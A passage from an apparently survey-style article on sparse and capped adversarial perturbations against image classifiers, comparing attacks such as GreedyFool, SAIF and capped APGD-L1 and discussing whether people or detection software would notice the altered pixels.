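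An attack with a local limit is also easier to defend against. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against dense, capped perturbations cut the success of Croce and Hein's locally limited attack from about 69% to 37%, but reduced CornerSearch's success with 10 unrestricted pixels only from about 97% to 86%. Training on locally limited attacks cut the success of those attacks to about 18% but gave almost no protection against unrestricted ones.

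### Learning where changes are hard to see

The local limit depends only on a pixel's immediate neighbours. Dong and colleagues argue that it therefore doesn't account for what the picture shows. They instead train a neural network to produce a distortion map, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. A high number means that a change there would be easy to see.

Two networks are trained against each other. The first draws a distortion map for a photograph, and a program adds random noise of up to 8 levels, reducing it wherever the map is high. The second is trained to distinguish the noisy photograph from the original, and the first scores well when the second fails. Marking every pixel as conspicuous would always achieve this by suppressing all the noise, so the first network also receives a small penalty for high numbers in its map. It therefore has to learn where noise can stay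 without the second network detecting it.

GreedyFool uses the finished map to choose pixels. It excludes the 30% of pixels rated most conspicuous, gives full weight to the 25% rated least conspicuous and uses a sliding scale for the rest. A second stage removes unnecessary changes. Even with some pixels excluded, GreedyFool needed to change only about a third as many as SparseFool in the earlier comparison, both with no cap and with a cap of 10.

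The map has two weaknesses as a guide to human vision. First, the judge during training was a network, which may detect patterns that people miss and vice versa. Second, the map was trained on faint noise spread over the picture. A spot that hides an 8-level change won't necessarily hide a pixel that turns pure magenta, so the map seems better suited to attacks with a tight cap than to full-range ones.

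### Limiting the number and the size together

SAIF represents a perturbation as the product of two parts: a mask that selects which colour values may change, and a set of amounts that sets how far each would move. The attack adjusts both parts together, so it can balance the choice of positions against the size of the changes. An attack that fixes the positions first may choose places where only a large change would work.

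SAIF fooled Inception V3 on 89% of pictures by changing up to 1,000 colour values, or 0.37% of the values in a 299 by 299 picture, by at most 10 levels each. Making the classifier choose a particular wrong label was harder. With the same 10-level cap, SAIF succeeded on only 14% of pictures with 1,000 values and needed 3,000 to reach 90%.

These papers count changes in different units, so comparing their results requires care. Dong and colleagues report that GreedyFool succeeded on 67% of pictures within 50 pixels at full range. In the tests by Imtiaz and colleagues, it succeeded on only 17% of pictures on Inception V3 within 50 colour values. Fifty colour values can be as few as 17 pixels, which probably explains much of the difference.

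The evidence that SAIF's changes are hard to see comes from its developers' own inspection. The SAIF paper describes the changes as only slightly noticeable in plain areas, such as a beige couch, and negligible elsewhere. It also calls the attack imperceptible without any cap. That seems doubtful given the thresholds Sen and colleagues measured, unless the actual changes were much smaller than the limit. This is possible because SAIF's search method tends to stay inside its limits instead of changing every value by the maximum allowed.

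A fixed cap treats every photograph alike, although some need larger changes than others. The attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* has no cap and instead pays a penalty that depends on its largest change. The penalty uses a smooth approximation of the maximum, in which the pressure on each change of size |δᵢ| is proportional to

exp(p·|δᵢ|).

With p = 50, the attack pushes down a change of 0.5 about 150 times as strongly as a change of 0.4. It therefore keeps shrinking whichever change is largest, as long as the classifier still makes a mistake. The paper reports 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the attack doesn't guarantee small changes, so a photograph that is hard to attack may end up with changes anyone could see.

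### Spreading a fixed total more thinly

Shirian and colleagues (October 2026) made the most thorough measurements of how a cap affects an attack's success. They took three existing attacks that limit the L1 distance (APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1), kept the limit on the total change fixed, and lowered the cap in steps from the full range to 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 levels. For each attack and classifier, they then picked the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success.

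The table gives the results on ImageNet for a standard ResNet-50. Lower LPIPS and DISTS values mean that the pictures are more alike.

| | APGD-L1 | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen cap, in levels | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Success without the cap | 89.0% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| Success with the cap | 85.0% | 83.4% | 88.8% |
| Fall in the median largest change | 97% | 80% | 84% |
| Fall in median LPIPS | 68% | 26% | 38% |
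| Fall in median DISTS | 62% | 18% | 33% |

APGD-L1 lost only about 4 percentage points when no value could move by more than 4 levels. It made up for the smaller changes by making many more of them. Shirian and colleagues measure this spread as

(L1 distance)² / (L2 distance)²,

which equals n if n values all change by the same amount. When they compared capped and uncapped APGD-L1 perturbations with the same total, the median rose from 215 values to 1,770. That is still only 1.2% of the picture's colour values, but it is a long way from an attack on 20 or 50 pixels. An attack that uses its whole L1 limit of 20 at a cap of 4 levels has to change at least 1,275 values, or 425 pixels.

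The similarity scores also depended on the attack as much as on the cap. Without a cap, FMN-L1 had a median LPIPS of 0.0041, lower than APGD-L1's 0.0049 after the cap reduced its score by 68%. This is probably because FMN-L1 looks for the smallest change that works.

Some of the success rates depend partly on how well the attack searched. On ViT-B/16, a classifier with a different architecture, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed solutions. At the chosen cap of 4 levels, the attack succeeded on 67.3% of pictures, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but 85% of the rate at 32 levels, the best result. A better uncapped search would make the cap appear to reduce the success rate more.

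Shirian and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 by running APGD-L1 up to five times per picture. The attack did better with a cap of 64 levels than with no cap, by 4 percentage points after one run and 2 after five.

Capping a perturbation only after the attack has finished works much worse. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 16 levels, the success rates were:

| | Attack obeys the cap throughout | Changes cut down to the cap afterwards |
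|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 92.2% | 46.7% |
| FMN-L1 | 91.9% | 3.8% |

Shrinking large pixel changes after an attack has finished weakens the perturbation, and the attack can no longer compensate by changing other pixels. This affects FMN-L1 most, presumably because it is designed to find a change barely large enough to alter the label, so undoing almost any of that change restores the correct label.

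Results were much less consistent for models with adversarial training, and no single cap would suit all of them. On XCiT, which had been trained against dense perturbations, APGD-L1 didn't keep 95% of its success under any of the caps, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. SLIDE did on the same ImageNet model, with a cap of 4 levels. APGD-L1 kept 95% of its success with a cap of 32 levels on a CIFAR-10 model trained specifically against L1 attacks, and with a cap of 64 on one trained against several kinds of perturbation.

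Shirian and colleagues say that lower LPIPS and DISTS values don't prove that people can't see the changes. A change of four levels is well below the threshold estimated earlier for one isolated pixel, but it is also the size at which people typically noticed FGSM on the panda. These perturbations affect far fewer values than FGSM does, so their threshold could be anywhere between the two, and nobody has tested it with observers.

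### A hidden patch, tested on people

Few attacks designed to be hard to see have been tested on people. *IAP* (2025) tested one, an adversarial patch, by asking 28 participants to compare altered pictures with clean ones. They detected 4.2% of its patches, compared with 94.5% of the patches from an ordinary attack. The second figure shows that the participants were paying attention and that the procedure could reveal a visible change. The 4.2% rate is more impressive because they could see the clean picture beside the altered one.

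However, participants could answer that neither picture looked adversarial, and someone who had just seen several garish patches might well give that answer for a faint one. In a stricter test, people would be told that one picture in each pair had been altered and would have to choose which.

The result doesn't carry over to scattered pixels. A patch is one connected region, and one that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image contains about 2,500 pixels, 50 times as many as a 50-pixel attack may change. With that many pixels, an attack can make small, gradual changes, so that each altered pixel resembles the altered ones next to it. An attack on a few scattered pixels has to change each one by a large amount, and the pixels around each one are unaltered.

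A viewer will also miss a faint patch completely if they never look closely at that part of the image, while 50 scattered pixels give them 50 chances to notice a change. But once they notice one corner of a patch, the rest is right beside it.

### Who would be looking

All these limits weaken an attack, so an attacker would accept them only if someone might look at the picture and act on what they saw. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers had rarely checked whether this was likely. They sorted attacks by what the attacker can do in practice. Most papers assumed the strictest case, in which the attacker is given a picture and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect next to the original. Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing real situation that required this.

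Most of their examples involve looser rules for the attacker. A pirated sports stream has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers want to see the match and won't report a few odd pixels. A spammer has to keep the advertisement readable, but can otherwise write the message from scratch. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything, since the owner isn't there to watch. Nobody in these cases compares two versions of a picture.

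Gilmer and colleagues also point out that attackers will choose the easiest method. Much of the literature justifies studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but an attacker could simply knock the sign over.

This argument is strong against the claim that an attack must be invisible to be dangerous, but it is a weaker reason to ignore visibility, because people do inspect some pictures before a decision takes effect. Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to assess photographs of damaged cars, and an employee looks at each expensive claim. The employee has no unaltered version to compare with the photograph, so the changes only have to avoid looking suspicious. Fifty magenta and cyan dots on a grey door would probably look suspicious, but fifty slightly darkened pixels in a gravel driveway probably wouldn't.

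How the insurer's software handles the file could matter more than any of the limits. If a customer uploads a photograph 4,000 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 224 by averaging, each pixel that reaches the classifier is the average of a block about 18 pixels wide. To turn one of those pixels white, the customer would have to whiten the whole block of more than 300 pixels, and the employee would see a white square in the full-size photograph. An attacker could change single pixels only by altering the picture after the software had shrunk it. An employee who checked the original upload would then see nothing wrong, however bright the changed pixels were.

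Attackers who want to reuse a method have another reason to hide it. An attack with a visible pattern may still succeed, but an engineer who later investigates the classifier's mistakes will see the pattern and know what to look for.

### Stray pixels without an attacker

Visibility matters even less if sparse changes stand in for accidents, such as the failed pixels and dirty windshields that Croce and Hein mention. *SparseFool* gives the examples of sunlight reflecting off raindrops on a stop sign, and scattered flowers in a field that lead a drone to spray pesticide in the wrong place. Nobody is trying to hide these things, and the picture usually goes straight from a camera to a computer, though a person who saw the dirt would wipe it off.

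Attacks are far too pessimistic as models of accidents, though, because dirt doesn't land where it would best fool the network. *SparseFool* tested random changes by setting randomly chosen colour values to either 0 or 255, changing as many in each channel as its attack typically did. This altered the label on 9.6 to 18.2% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the network, while the attack altered it on all of them.

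Label changes in one picture in ten or more are still a lot for so little damage. For many of these pictures, the classifier had probably scored its original label only slightly above another. For camera makers, the random test gives a more realistic estimate of the risk, and the attack gives an upper limit on what very bad luck could do.

Scattered pixels of extreme colour also resemble some accidental defects more than others. A dead pixel is a good match, although it stays in the same place in every picture from that camera. Dirt on a windshield or lens is usually out of focus, so it darkens or blurs a larger area instead of leaving sharp dots.

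### What software can catch

A program can look for altered pixels even when no person does. It checks every pixel and isn't limited by fatigue or eye movements, as people are. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that caught sparse attacks in nearly every setting tested.

Full-range changes are easy to detect with a simple program. For each colour value, the program can find the median of the 3 by 3 square around it and flag the pixel if the value differs from the median by more than, say, 60 levels. An isolated altered pixel barely affects the median, because the other eight values in the square are unchanged. A white pixel on a mid-grey wall differs from the median by 128 levels, so the program flags it.

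Ordinary photographs also contain glints and specks, so the program has to count the pixels it flags. If it wrongly flags one ordinary pixel in 10,000, a 224 by 224 picture has about five false flags on average, and almost every untouched picture has at least one. If the false flags are independent, only about one untouched picture in 4,000 has 15 or more. An attack that changes 50 pixels to extreme colours would therefore stand out, but one that changes a single pixel would be hard to tell from a false flag. Real false flags aren't independent, and a photograph of falling snow could have enough of them to be mistaken for an attack.

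Software can also catch changes too small for people to see. In the slightly noisy sky from the earlier table, Croce and Hein's limit lets a blue value of 220 rise to 225 while its neighbours stay between 219 and 221. Someone at a desk probably wouldn't see that, but a program with a lower threshold for smooth areas could detect it, unless compression had already added errors of the same size. In the grass, the green value could rise from 120 to 134, but its neighbours range from 90 to 160, so neither the program nor a person would be likely to pick it out.

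Any detection rate depends on whether the attacker knew about the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detection methods they examined by designing attacks with the detector in mind. An attacker who expects a check for isolated extreme pixels has a reason to use a cap or a local limit even if no person will see the picture. These restrictions would make the attack less effective, as in the fall from 93% to 62% at 200 pixels, reported above, for the attack that Dong and colleagues tested.
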